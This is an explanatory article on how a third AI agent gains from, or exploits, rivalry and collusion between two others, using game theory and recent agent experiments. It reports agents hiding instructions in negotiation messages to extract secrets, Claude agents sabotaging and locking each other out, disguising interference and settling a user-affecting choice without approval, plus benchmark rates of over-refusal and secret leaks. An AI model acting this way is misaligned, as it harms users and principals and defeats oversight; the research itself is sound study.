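# Third-party advantage and collusion among interacting AI agents

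## What changes when a third agent joins two others

Third-party advantage is the extra payoff that one agent gets because two others are rivals, or because they collude, compared with a stated alternative. For example, when two shops on the same street compete, the customer pays less than if the shopkeepers agreed on a price. Sociologists and economists have studied this effect in people and firms for over a century. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because language-model agents have begun to bargain, trade and judge alongside one another. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The agent sends messages, makes offers and closes deals, often without checking with the principal, who sets its rewards.

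Third-party advantage and collusion both require at least three agents. A buyer's agent may face two sellers, a negotiator may face two counterparts who each want a deal, and a judge, human or AI, may have to choose between two debaters. The third agent is the one whose gain or loss is in question, so it could also be a seller facing two buyers.

The size of the harm from collusion depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to a buyer, and a lone seller would accept anything above $60. If they split the difference, the price is $80 and the buyer gains $20. If a second seller with the same limit joins and the two undercut each other down to about $60, the buyer gains about $40, which is $20 more than with one seller. If the two sellers instead agree on $90, the buyer gains $10, which is $10 less than with one seller and about $30 less than with two competing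 sellers. Both figures are correct, so a report of "the harm from collusion" is ambiguous unless it states the comparison.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a small, real market of this kind. For a week, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget and without human intervention, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One lab-grown ruby was sold in parallel runs of the market. An agent running on Opus 4.5, the stronger model, asked $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. An agent on the smaller Haiku 4.5 asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 gap. Only the $5 above the Opus agent's asking price seems to come from competition, and a single stone is too little evidence to estimate the effect. Across repeat sales of the same items, Anthropic found that Opus agents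 got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, where the median price was $12. A clean test of third-party advantage therefore has to keep the models the same and vary only the competition between agents.

Few experiments test what happens when a third agent joins two others. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) pits one buyer against one seller over real consumer products. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) has many buyers and sellers, each with private preferences, but models each negotiation as a conversation between one buyer and one seller, and a rival seller matters mainly as an alternative for the buyer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for mostly testing agents on single tasks or in structured pairs. Negotiations between two agents can also produce lopsided results without a third party. According to Clubic's *Les agents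 IA négocient à votre place*, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from a competition at MIT, and one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed its opponent to reveal private information.

### Simmel's three roles

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), argued that going from two members to three changes a group more than any later addition does. In one of his examples, a household's only servant tends to identify with the employer's interests, having nobody else to side with. Two servants can side with each other against the employer, but the employer can also play on their jealousy of each other to keep both obedient, which is impossible with one. The same three people can therefore end up in opposite arrangements,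 and the size of the group alone does not determine which one.

Simmel described three roles that a third party can take. As a peacemaker, it serves the group, either as a mediator, who helps the two sides reach their own agreement (largely by passing on each side's claims without the anger), or as an arbitrator, to whom they hand over the decision. As *tertius gaudens* (Latin for "the third who rejoices"), it uses a conflict between the others for its own ends. Simmel's fullest example is the buying public under free competition. Buyers depend on the sellers as a body but on no single seller, so they can set terms, though he added that a coalition of sellers would at once reverse the relationship. Under *divide et impera* ("divide and rule"), the third party deliberately splits the other two to gain control or a prize.

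The cases therefore differ in whose ends the third party serves and who caused the split, though the categories can overlap. Simmel conceded that profiting from a quarrel and provoking one are not always separable in practice, and that everyday peacemaking often mixes mediation with arbitration. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a company demonstration, describes software that also mixes the two. An "Arbiter" made of fixed code stands between a consumer's agent and a hotel's. The buyer sets a mandate, the seller submits a sealed bid, and the Arbiter works out whether a deal is possible within those limits. This is partly arbitration, but the consumer must still approve the deal before any money moves, so the final decision belongs to one of the parties, as it does in mediation.

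A judge of two debaters is both an arbitrator and a *tertius gaudens*, a third party that benefits from a conflict between two others. The judge benefits because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Like any *tertius gaudens*, it is vulnerable to a pact between the two.

A third agent gains from standing between two rivals only if it has some power of its own and some freedom in using it. A buyer's agent ordered to accept the first offer under $100 lacks that freedom, so a second seller doesn't help it. In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* (1896), Simmel observed that a subordinate with two quarrelling superiors often ends up crushed between them.

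### Payoffs, equilibrium and zero-sum games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these relations precisely. A payoff is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. For an AI agent, the analyst has to specify whose value the payoff represents, because the reward the agent pursues can differ from the profit its principal wants.

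A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Two players might still gain by changing their strategies together, and this possibility becomes important when there are three players.

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, which can be set to zero. With two players, if A gets *v* then B gets −*v*. Any joint plan that raises A's payoff to *v* + 1 lowers B's to −*v* − 1, and a payment from one to the other doesn't change the total. No plan can leave both better off, so they have no reason to collude. They also don't need to trust each other because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes, an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does.

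With a third player, the payoffs satisfy A + B + C = 0, so A and B together receive exactly what C loses and share an interest in making C lose more. In a simple coin game, three players show heads or tails at the same moment. If all three match, nobody pays; otherwise the odd one out pays $1 to each of the others. If each player tosses a fair coin independently, each is the odd one out a quarter of the time (losing $2), in the winning pair half the time (gaining $1), and in a three-way match the remaining quarter, for an average of zero. This is a Nash equilibrium because heads and tails do equally well against two opponents who toss fair coins.

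If A and B secretly toss one coin before each round and both show its result, C matches them half the time and pays $2 the other half. C therefore loses $1 a round on average, while A and B each gain 50 cents, and C can't reduce this loss alone. Since the rules are the same for all three, any two could do this to the third. The pact depends on secrecy, because if A and B showed heads every time, C would notice, copy them and stop losing.

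Two players in a three-player zero-sum game can both gain only if some joint plan lowers the third player's payoff, and not every such game has one. But many contests that seem to involve only two players also have a third party at whose expense both can gain. Two sellers competing for one customer at a fixed price are in a zero-sum game, because one's sale is the other's lost sale. If they can choose the price, both can gain at the customer's expense by raising it and taking turns making the sale.

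### Cooperation, coalition and collusion

A coalition is any subset of agents that coordinate their actions, and the word implies no blame. Agents cooperate when they work together towards an outcome that suits them. A coalition colludes when its coordination harms someone outside it or defeats the purpose of the rules it acts under.

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents fail. They ask whether cooperation is desirable in the setting and how far the agents' objectives agree.

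| Is cooperation wanted? | The agents' objectives | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Partly shared | Conflict |
| Yes | Wholly opposed | None: one side can gain only what the other loses |
| No | Any | Collusion |

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite sharing a goal. In the report's experiment, one copy of GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and another to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, including less obvious failures such as overfishing a shared lake. The report considers it likely that miscoordination will fade as models improve, since better communication helps agents who want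 the same thing. It does not extend this forecast to conflict or collusion, where greater ability may make the results worse.

They admit that there is "no universal definition" of collusion. They write that the word generally means secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, but for AI they use it to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Several parts of the human concept are hard to apply to machines. It can be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they only watch and respond to each other's moves, may also fail, because two systems' choices can align through a common cause. For example, two sellers' agents built on the same model might settle on the same high price simply because they reason alike, without communicating or reacting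 to each other.

The harder problem is that the word "unwanted" doesn't specify who objects. Suppose two small sellers pool their stock to win an order that only a large seller could have filled alone. The buyer gets a better price, but the large seller loses the sale. Simmel describes a case with more at stake. English trades in his day fought over the right to certain jobs, and an employer could press each trade by threatening to give the work to another. He reported a proposal to fix a standard wage for each kind of work, which would have stopped the employer from playing the trades off against each other to drive down pay. This would be very useful cooperation for the workers, but to the employer, the *tertius gaudens* who had benefited from their rivalry, it would be an agreement between suppliers to fix a price.

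Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem and warn that penalizing every kind of coordination would also deter the useful kinds. No definition removes the problem. A test that looked only for harm to outsiders would condemn the small sellers, so anyone alleging collusion has to identify the outsider who loses, the rules in force and their purpose. If the rules exist to get buyers a fair price, an agreement to charge $90 for the bicycle clearly defeats that purpose, but the small sellers' pooled bid does not.

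### When a pact lasts

Even a profitable agreement gives each member a reason to cheat. If two sellers agree on a high price, either can undercut the other and take all the customers, at least until the other notices. The prospect of later rounds can hold them to the agreement.

Let N be a seller's payoff per round without a pact, C its payoff per round under the pact, and D its one-time payoff from defection, with D larger than C and C larger than N. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to the present one. Suppose that the other seller sees a defection at once and never cooperates again. Keeping the pact for good is then worth

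C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ),

while defecting now is worth D once and N in every later round:

D + δN / (1 − δ).

The pact holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ D(1 − δ) + δN, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is what a seller gains immediately by defecting, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff in that round and its payoff in each round afterward. With N = 0, C = 10 and D = 18, the threshold is 8/18, or 4/9. At that value the pact is worth 10 ÷ 5/9 = 18, the same as a single defection. If δ is only 0.3, the pact is worth about 14.3, so a seller does better to cheat. The pact's value rises to 100 at δ = 0.9.

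For software agents, δ can represent the chance that the same two agents meet again, rather than patience. The pact then holds only if that chance is at least 4 in 9 after every round. Idowu and colleagues list conditions under which economists find collusion easier to sustain, and several correspond to terms in the formula. Frequent meetings among a few firms raise δ. High barriers to entry protect C by keeping out newcomers who would undercut the agreed price. The derivation also assumed instant detection, which requires good monitoring inside the cartel. If a defector can collect D for two rounds before the other seller notices, the condition becomes δ² ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), which raises the threshold in the example from 4/9 to 2/3.

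The derivation also assumes that the agents don't know in advance which round will be the last. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), buyers' and sellers' agents both name prices, sellers can message all the other sellers, and a run lasts 30 rounds. Purely self-interested sellers who knew that number would defect in round 30, because they would have no future profits from collusion to protect. Expecting this, they would defect in round 29 too, and so on back to the first round. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models reason this way, and also whether they form a pact in the first place, because competing in every round is an equilibrium too, whatever the value of δ.

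## How a third agent gains from a rivalry it did not start

The third agent, Simmel's *tertius gaudens*, can profit from a quarrel it did not cause. This passive advantage is the difference between what the third agent gets while the other two are rivals and what it would get if one of them were absent or if the two had reached an agreement.

Rivalry can help a third agent in two ways. The rivals may bid against each other for something the third agent controls, such as its money or a small party's deciding vote. They may also wear each other down, which can help even an agent that controls nothing anyone wants.

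### Rivals who bid against each other

Suppose two sellers can each supply a good at a cost of 10, and a buyer values it at 20. A sale at price p creates a gain of 10, of which the buyer keeps 20 − p and the seller keeps p − 10. Suppose the sellers take turns undercutting each other. If one asks 18, the other would rather sell at 17 and earn 7 than lose the sale and earn nothing. The same reasoning applies at every price noticeably above 10, so the price falls to about 10 and the buyer keeps nearly the whole gain.

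As with the bicycle, the buyer's advantage depends on which lone seller we compare competition with. It is 10 if that seller could insist on a price of 20, but only 5 if the seller would split the difference at 15. In both cases, the advantage comes entirely from what a seller would have earned, and competition adds no value because the good costs 10 and is worth 20 throughout.

When the sellers' costs differ, the less efficient seller's cost determines the price, so the gain to the buyer, as the third agent, depends on how low that seller can credibly bid. If the second seller's cost is 14, it drops out at that price, and the first seller wins the sale at just under 14. The buyer then keeps 6, only 1 more than it would get by splitting the difference with the first seller alone. Cutting the first seller's cost from 10 to 8 wouldn't lower the auction price.

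The buyer also has to be free to switch, and each seller has to be able to fill the order. If there were two buyers and each seller had only one unit, a seller who lost one buyer could serve the other, and most of the pressure to undercut would disappear. And the sellers have to compete, which Claude agents failed to do in a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), even when they could not message each other.

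### Rivals who weaken each other

The standard model of rivals wearing each other down is the three-way duel, or "truel". Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, analyze a version in which Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob two-thirds, and Charles always. They fire repeatedly in that order until one is left. Ammunition is unlimited, and anyone may fire into the air.

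Bob and Charles would each prefer to face Alice in the final duel, so they aim at each other. To find Alice's best first move, start with the duels that could follow. Let p be her chance of beating Bob when she shoots first. She wins at once with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 × 1/3 they both miss and the duel starts again. So

p = 1/3 + (2/9)p, which gives p = 3/7.

If Bob shoots first, Alice survives only if he misses, which has a probability of 1/3. She then shoots first and has a 3/7 chance of winning, so her overall chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against Charles, who never misses, her chance is 1/3 if she shoots first and zero if he does.

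Now suppose Alice fires into the air. Bob shoots at Charles and hits with probability 2/3, which leaves Alice with the first shot against Bob. If Bob misses, Charles kills him, and Alice has one shot at Charles. Her chance of survival is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 0.397.

If she aims at Charles instead, a hit leaves her in a duel in which Bob shoots first, and a miss leaves her exactly where firing into the air would have:

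1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 0.312.

Aiming at Bob is even worse, because if she hits him, Charles kills her next. That option gives 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or about 0.265.

So Alice does better by missing on purpose. Hitting Charles would cut her chance of survival from 25/63 to 1/7, because it would end the fight between Bob and Charles that protects her and give Bob the first shot at her. When she misses on purpose, Bob survives with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63 and Charles with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63. Alice, the worst shot, therefore has the best chance, though only by 1/63, and Charles, the perfect shot, has the worst.

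Suppose Bob and Charles agreed to kill Alice before turning on each other. She would get only one shot while both were alive, because Charles would kill her if Bob missed. Her best option would be to aim at Charles, which would give her a 1/3 × 1/7 = 3/63 chance of surviving. The rivalry raises that chance to 25/63, a gain of about 35 percentage points.

The result therefore depends heavily on the absence of a pact, and Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* explicitly rules out alliances. A pact between Bob and Charles to shoot at Alice would raise Bob's chance of winning from 0.381 to 0.434 and Charles's from 0.222 to 0.519, provided both kept to it. But if Alice missed, Bob would have a strong reason to cheat, because shooting at her as agreed would give him a 2/9 chance of winning, while shooting at Charles would give him at least 8/21.

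A truce among all three players would remove the third player's advantage. Flitney and Abbott assume that each player prefers to survive with as few others as possible, but players who only wanted to stay alive could all fire into the air forever.

The order of fire also matters. If Charles went first, he would kill Bob, and Alice would have a single shot and a 1/3 chance of winning, against 2/3 for Charles. Amengual and Toral also study a version in which chance decides who shoots next. In a two-person duel under that rule, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their hit rate. With all three playing, Bob and Charles are equally likely to die first if everyone aims at the strongest opponent. Alice then has a 1/3 chance of beating Bob or a 1/4 chance of beating Charles, depending on who survives. Her overall chance is 7/24, compared with 8/24 for Bob and 9/24 for Charles, so the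 better shots are again more likely to win.

For some hit rates, the weakest player still has the best chance of winning when the shooting order is random. With rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, Amengual and Toral find that the weakest player wins 36.2% of the time, against 34.8% for the middle player and 29.0% for the strongest. Its advantage here comes only from the other two shooting at each other, not from a favourable turn or a deliberate miss.

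Firing into the air pays only if the middle player is a real threat to the strongest. *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives a general condition for the case where the weakest fires first and the strongest last. When the strongest never misses, it simplifies: with hit rates m for the middle player and w for the weakest, the weakest should aim at the strongest only if

(1 − m)²(1 − w) > m.

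For Alice, the left side is 2/27 and the right side is 2/3, so she should hold fire. If Bob hit only 20% of the time and Alice 10%, the left side would be 0.576 and the right side 0.2, and she should help him eliminate Charles. Waiting for one rival to eliminate another makes no sense if the first is unlikely to succeed. Once m is above about 0.38, the condition fails for any w.

Amengual and Toral give one reason to doubt that these results carry over to agents that argue or trade without eliminating each other. In another version of their model, players try to convert each other to an opinion, and converts then argue for their new opinion. With the same rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the most persuasive opinion wins 38.6% of the time and the least persuasive 23.4%. A convert adds to the total force that the weakest player faces, whereas a defeated gunman reduces it. If two AI agents fight over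 customers or computing power and the winner absorbs what the loser had, the third agent may end up facing one much stronger opponent.

### When the fight damages what everyone uses

Real rivals often share something with the bystander that fighting can damage, whereas the bullets in a truel hit only the players. The two sellers with costs of 10 in the earlier example might also block each other's deliveries, so that the buyer's order fails to arrive with probability f. If the buyer pays 10 on delivery and nothing otherwise, it can expect to gain 10(1 − f), compared with a certain 5 from a lone seller charging 15. Once more than half of the deliveries fail, the buyer would be better off without the rivalry, even though the rivals charge less.

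In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents fought over a shared resource. Each four-hour episode put three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine ran a Python program. Each agent had instructions to rewrite that program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and at first none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

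All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and retaliated with sabotage. Agents disabled each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Some disguised their interference as the work of another agent.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled, with dozens unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

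Some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but only after one agent had won by force and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force faster.

All three agents in the experiment were parties to the conflict, and Anthropic recorded how it ended but did not measure what anyone outside it gained. The experiment does show why the truel is a poor guide to this kind of dispute. Alice can hold fire in the truel because she is still in the game when one of her opponents falls, whereas an agent that gives up for good leaves the program to whoever stays and gains nothing by being passive. Anyone who relied on the program would have had three agents repeatedly replacing it. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its peers' access because the alternative was "an infinite deploy war that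 makes prod unusable", "prod" being the live system that people use.

Users could lose even when their agents made peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded when they lost. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost their task in an agreement that none of them had approved. It is right about the missing approval, but two users would have lost under any final choice because the program could end up in only one language. The contest took away the users' say in which two. Other truces preserved more of that say, because the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

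According to the same commentary, the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full administrative control, two conditions that rarely coincide in normal use. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the design, but the 98% figure can't be used to estimate how such conflicts end in practice, let alone how often they start.

Rivals can also harm bystanders without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A fourth agent with a single job to submit would probably have had trouble getting it accepted.

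### Third-party advantage or plain bargaining strength

An agent that does well among several others may simply be a better negotiator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games, with over 30 models and up to ten agents per game, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties, or decided together which projects to fund from a shared budget. The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, and varied how much reasoning text a model could write before it acted.

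More capable agents helped the group capture more of the total value available, but they also took more from weaker agents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models. A principal who switches to a more capable agent may therefore increase the total value of a deal and still leave the other side worse off. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve an agent's results. One version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that in highly competitive games, increasing capability no longer has a consistently positive or negative effect.

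Whether an agent "takes too much" depends on the standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis of the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for dividing items and negotiating accords. This is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. For shared projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays according to how much it values the project. It finds the clearest signs of exploitation in item division and diplomatic accords. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that treaty bargaining is more stable than the other two games when agents differ in capability. The two findings concern somewhat different measures, but together they make it hard to say which kind of negotiation best protects a weak agent.

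Even without a third party, a strong agent can outbargain a weak one, and a weak agent can lose through its own mistakes. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which compares ten models across six strategic games, a model's earnings in a contract negotiation closely followed its overall rank (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). The value that the parties created together followed rank less closely, at 0.54. With one exception, only the five weaker models made the mistake of accepting deals that were worse for them than walking away.

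To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's strength and the rivalry independently. Here is how the results might look for the good that costs 10 and is worth 20, with invented prices:

| | Price from one seller | Price from two competing sellers | Gain from rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buyer's agent | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Weak buyer's agent | 17 | 12 | 5 |

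In the first column, where there is no rivalry, the strong agent pays 4 less than the weak one, and that difference comes entirely from bargaining strength. Across each row, the agent's saving is its third-party advantage. In this example the weak agent gains more from the rivalry, because the sellers' undercutting gives it some of the discount it would otherwise have had to bargain for. Zhang and colleagues' main result compares strong agents with weak ones, so it is evidence of bargaining strength, not of how much any agent gained because two others were rivals.

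Their games with more than two agents could still help test the truel's prediction that strength attracts attack. If weaker agents ganged up on the most capable one, its advantage should shrink as the group grew. The thesis has only preliminary results on this, but in them capable agents can keep their advantage in larger groups and sometimes increase it. The thesis suggests that this could happen through coalitions or focal points (options that stand out enough for everyone to expect the others to settle on them). A strong negotiator, unlike Charles, may be worth having as a partner, and the weaker agents may not recognise which agent is the strong one.

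## How a third agent sets two others against each other

In divide-and-rule, a third agent deliberately creates or maintains a split between two others in order to profit from it. The third agent's own move has to cause the split or keep it going, and the agent has to end up better off than if the two had stayed together. Alice, who fires into the air in the three-way duel, isn't dividing anyone, because Bob and Charles would shoot at each other without her help. Nor is a customer who asks two competing shops for quotes. But if the shops had agreed on a price, and the customer made the agreement collapse by falsely telling each that the other was selling for less, the customer would have divided them. The term is morally neutral, since it covers cases most people would approve of, such as breaking up a cartel.

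An experimenter can test whether a software agent caused a quarrel between two others by rerunning the same situation without that agent's move and seeing whether the two still split. Among people, it is often hard to prove that someone caused a quarrel.

The strategy works best under three conditions:

- If one agent accepts the third agent's offer, the other is worse off.
- The third agent can offer the two different terms, or hide from each what it offers the other.
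- The two cannot bind themselves to a common answer.

Economists have studied all three in exclusive contracts, in which a customer promises not to buy from a seller's rivals.

### Paying one customer to harm another

Economists of the Chicago school argued that a seller could not profitably use such contracts to shut out a rival. As Gratz and Reisinger (2011) summarise the argument in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, the seller gains less from keeping the rival out than its customers lose, so it cannot afford to compensate them for signing. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) objected in *Naked Exclusion* that the seller may not need every customer to sign. In their example, a rival has to serve at least 15 of the 100 customers to operate efficiently. Once 86 have signed, the remaining 14 are too few, and the rival stays out.

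The smallest version has two customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller gains 12 by keeping the rival out, each customer loses 9 because prices stay high, and the rival will have too little business to enter if even one customer signs. Compensating both customers would cost 18, which is more than the seller gains. But the seller can pay one of them 9 (plus a little to make signing worthwhile) and keep 3. The customer who signs breaks even, and the other loses 9 without compensation. Leaving aside the rival's lost profit, the seller and the two customers are 6 worse off in total. If the two customers had decided together, the seller would have gained nothing, so its third-party advantage is 3.

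More generally, a seller that gains G and needs k signatures from customers who each lose L can profitably buy those signatures outright whenever G > kL. Paying only for the signatures it needs halves the bill when it needs one of two customers. In the 100-customer example, it cuts the bill by only 14%, from 100L to 86L, so leaving some customers unpaid would save little by itself. The larger saving comes from the customers' fear of one another. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015) credit the idea that buyers fail to coordinate to Rasmusen and colleagues, and the divide-and-conquer offer to Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000).

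### Fear lowers the price of a signature

Suppose the seller approaches customer A first, and A knows that B is next. If A refuses, B will demand 9 to sign, because B's refusal would let the rival in. The seller will pay the 9, since that still leaves it with 3. So A cannot bring the rival in by refusing, and it loses 9 whether or not it signs. Any payment is better than none, so A signs for 1, or even for a cent, and the seller keeps almost the whole 12.

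The threat is credible only because the seller's gain exceeds one customer's loss. If the seller gained only 8 from keeping the rival out, it would not pay 9 to B, so A could safely refuse a low offer.

Fear can also work when the seller makes both customers the same offer at the same time. If it offers each of them 1, A's payoffs are:

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | −8 | −8 |
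| A refuses | −9 | 0 |

A should make the same choice it expects B to make, whether to sign or refuse. Rasmusen and colleagues likewise argued that any of their 100 customers who believes the others will sign loses nothing by signing too. It is an equilibrium for A and B both to sign, and also for both to refuse, but they both prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation gives both players the best result but a player who cooperates alone does badly.

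We can calculate how much fear the seller needs. Let p be the payment and q the chance, in A's view, that B signs. Signing gives A p − 9 and refusing gives it −9q on average, so A signs if

q > 1 − p/9.

At a payment of 1, signing is worthwhile for A only if A is about 89% sure that B will sign too. The seller can afford at most 6 each if both sign, and at that payment a one-in-three chance that B will sign is enough. The seller can therefore divide and rule without making unequal offers, but it then depends on the customers already distrusting each other.

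Language models often fail to reach the best joint outcome in stag hunts. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-player scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, with each model playing against a copy of itself without communicating. On average, the models chose the best joint outcome in 57% of the stag hunts, ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. These scenarios did not involve a seller buying signatures, so the figures don't predict how often exclusion would succeed. But an agent that plays safe against its own copy would have the same reason to sell its signature cheaply.

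*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested exclusive contracts on human subjects. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, letting the buyers talk to each other reduced exclusion and led the seller to make more generous offers. When the seller could make them different offers, communication led it to use divide-and-conquer offers instead. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could discriminate. The working-paper version specifies that nothing the buyers said was binding. These results fit the model, in which talk can remove a customer's fear that the other will sign, but a promise to refuse does little once the seller offers one customer its full 9.

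The theory applies only in limited cases. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed in *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, part of a later exchange with Segal and Whinston, that the price of exclusionary contracts normally makes them unprofitable. Simpson and Wickelgren (2007) showed in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition* that the earlier results fail if the buyers are final consumers who can break the contract and pay damages.

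Economists disagree about the effects of exclusive contracts when the buyers are competing firms. Fumagalli and Motta (2006) argue that under fierce competition, a firm that refused to sign could buy from the rival seller and take business from the firms that had signed. Its orders alone would be enough for the rival to enter the market, so no firm would sign. Simpson and Wickelgren find that exclusive contracts can keep a rival out when buyers compete, even if breach is possible and the rival needs no minimum scale. Gratz and Reisinger describe a case in which the contracts lower the prices consumers pay.

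The seller's plan for the two customers above works only if one refusal cannot stop it. If the seller needed both signatures, each customer could block the plan alone and would demand 9. The seller would again have to pay 18 in total, and would give up.

### Dividing by information

An intermediary that talks to two parties separately can divide them without paying either. The seller could tell each customer in private that the other has already signed. A customer who believed this would sign for 1, but one who knows the seller would say it whether or not it was true should ignore it. The lie works only if the listener is credulous or the intermediary is accurate often enough to be relied on.

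An intermediary can also keep two parties apart without lying. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe a platform that knows a user's preference, a number θ with average 0 and variance 1. The owners of the agents on the platform don't know θ. Each chooses a setting a for its agent and loses ½(a − θ)² by missing the target. The platform wants the settings to follow θ on average, but it also wants them to differ from one another, because variety may make the whole system more robust. With two owners, and the weight on variety set to 1, the platform's payoff is

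½(a₁ + a₂)θ − ½a₁a₂.

The platform's best policy is to send one owner the recommendation ¾θ + e and the other ¾θ − e, where e is random noise. If θ is 2 and e is 0.5, one owner receives 2 and the other 1. Neither has better information, so each does best to follow its own recommendation, even if it knows exactly how the platform produces the numbers.

Averaged over all cases, this policy gives the platform 0.5625 and each owner −0.125. If the platform told both owners the truth, it would get 0.5 and each owner would get 0. The policy therefore gains the platform 0.0625 and loses the owners 0.25 in total. The owners could undo the scheme by sharing their messages and adding the two numbers, which cancels the noise and reveals θ. Madmon and Tennenholtz present the example as a useful form of mediation, and variety may well be worth having, but the same technique would also work for a platform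 with worse aims.

Language-model agents already work with two channels at once. In PrincipalBench, a benchmark that Li and Shi (2026) present in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a principal briefs the agent in one channel while a counterparty presses it for information or concessions in another. For example, an agent selling a used car for $15,000 knows that the owner would accept $12,000 and must not say so. It can fail by

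- revealing the figure
- giving in to pressure
- hinting that the owner is in a hurry
- putting the secret into a listing it drafts
- breaching the confidence of some other person
- refusing the principal's own reasonable requests.

The last kind is there so that an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

Nine of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested had a harm rate of 19.5% or less, three had rates between 53.6% and 75.3%, and one fell between the two groups. The high rates mostly reflect excessive caution rather than disloyalty. On the main set of items, the three models with the highest rates refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations and leaked secrets in only 3%. The nine models with the lowest rates leaked secrets in 12% of conversations, and in 18% on new items that Li and Shi wrote after training was complete.

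Those leaks would be more useful to someone trying to divide two parties, since an intermediary that learns A's limit from A's agent can use it when dealing with B. But PrincipalBench measures loyalty and leaks, not whether an agent uses its separate channels to turn two parties against each other. An agent has to be good at keeping those channels separate both to represent someone loyally and to divide two parties.

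### Sabotage in negotiations among several agents

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced negotiation games in which language-model agents with private priorities discuss a shared project, and some of them can be greedy or adversarial. One agent opens with its preferred deal, the others respond over a fixed number of rounds, and the first agent then picks the final proposal. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) cites that work in warning that a single adversarial participant can steer the agreement or form a coalition against another party.

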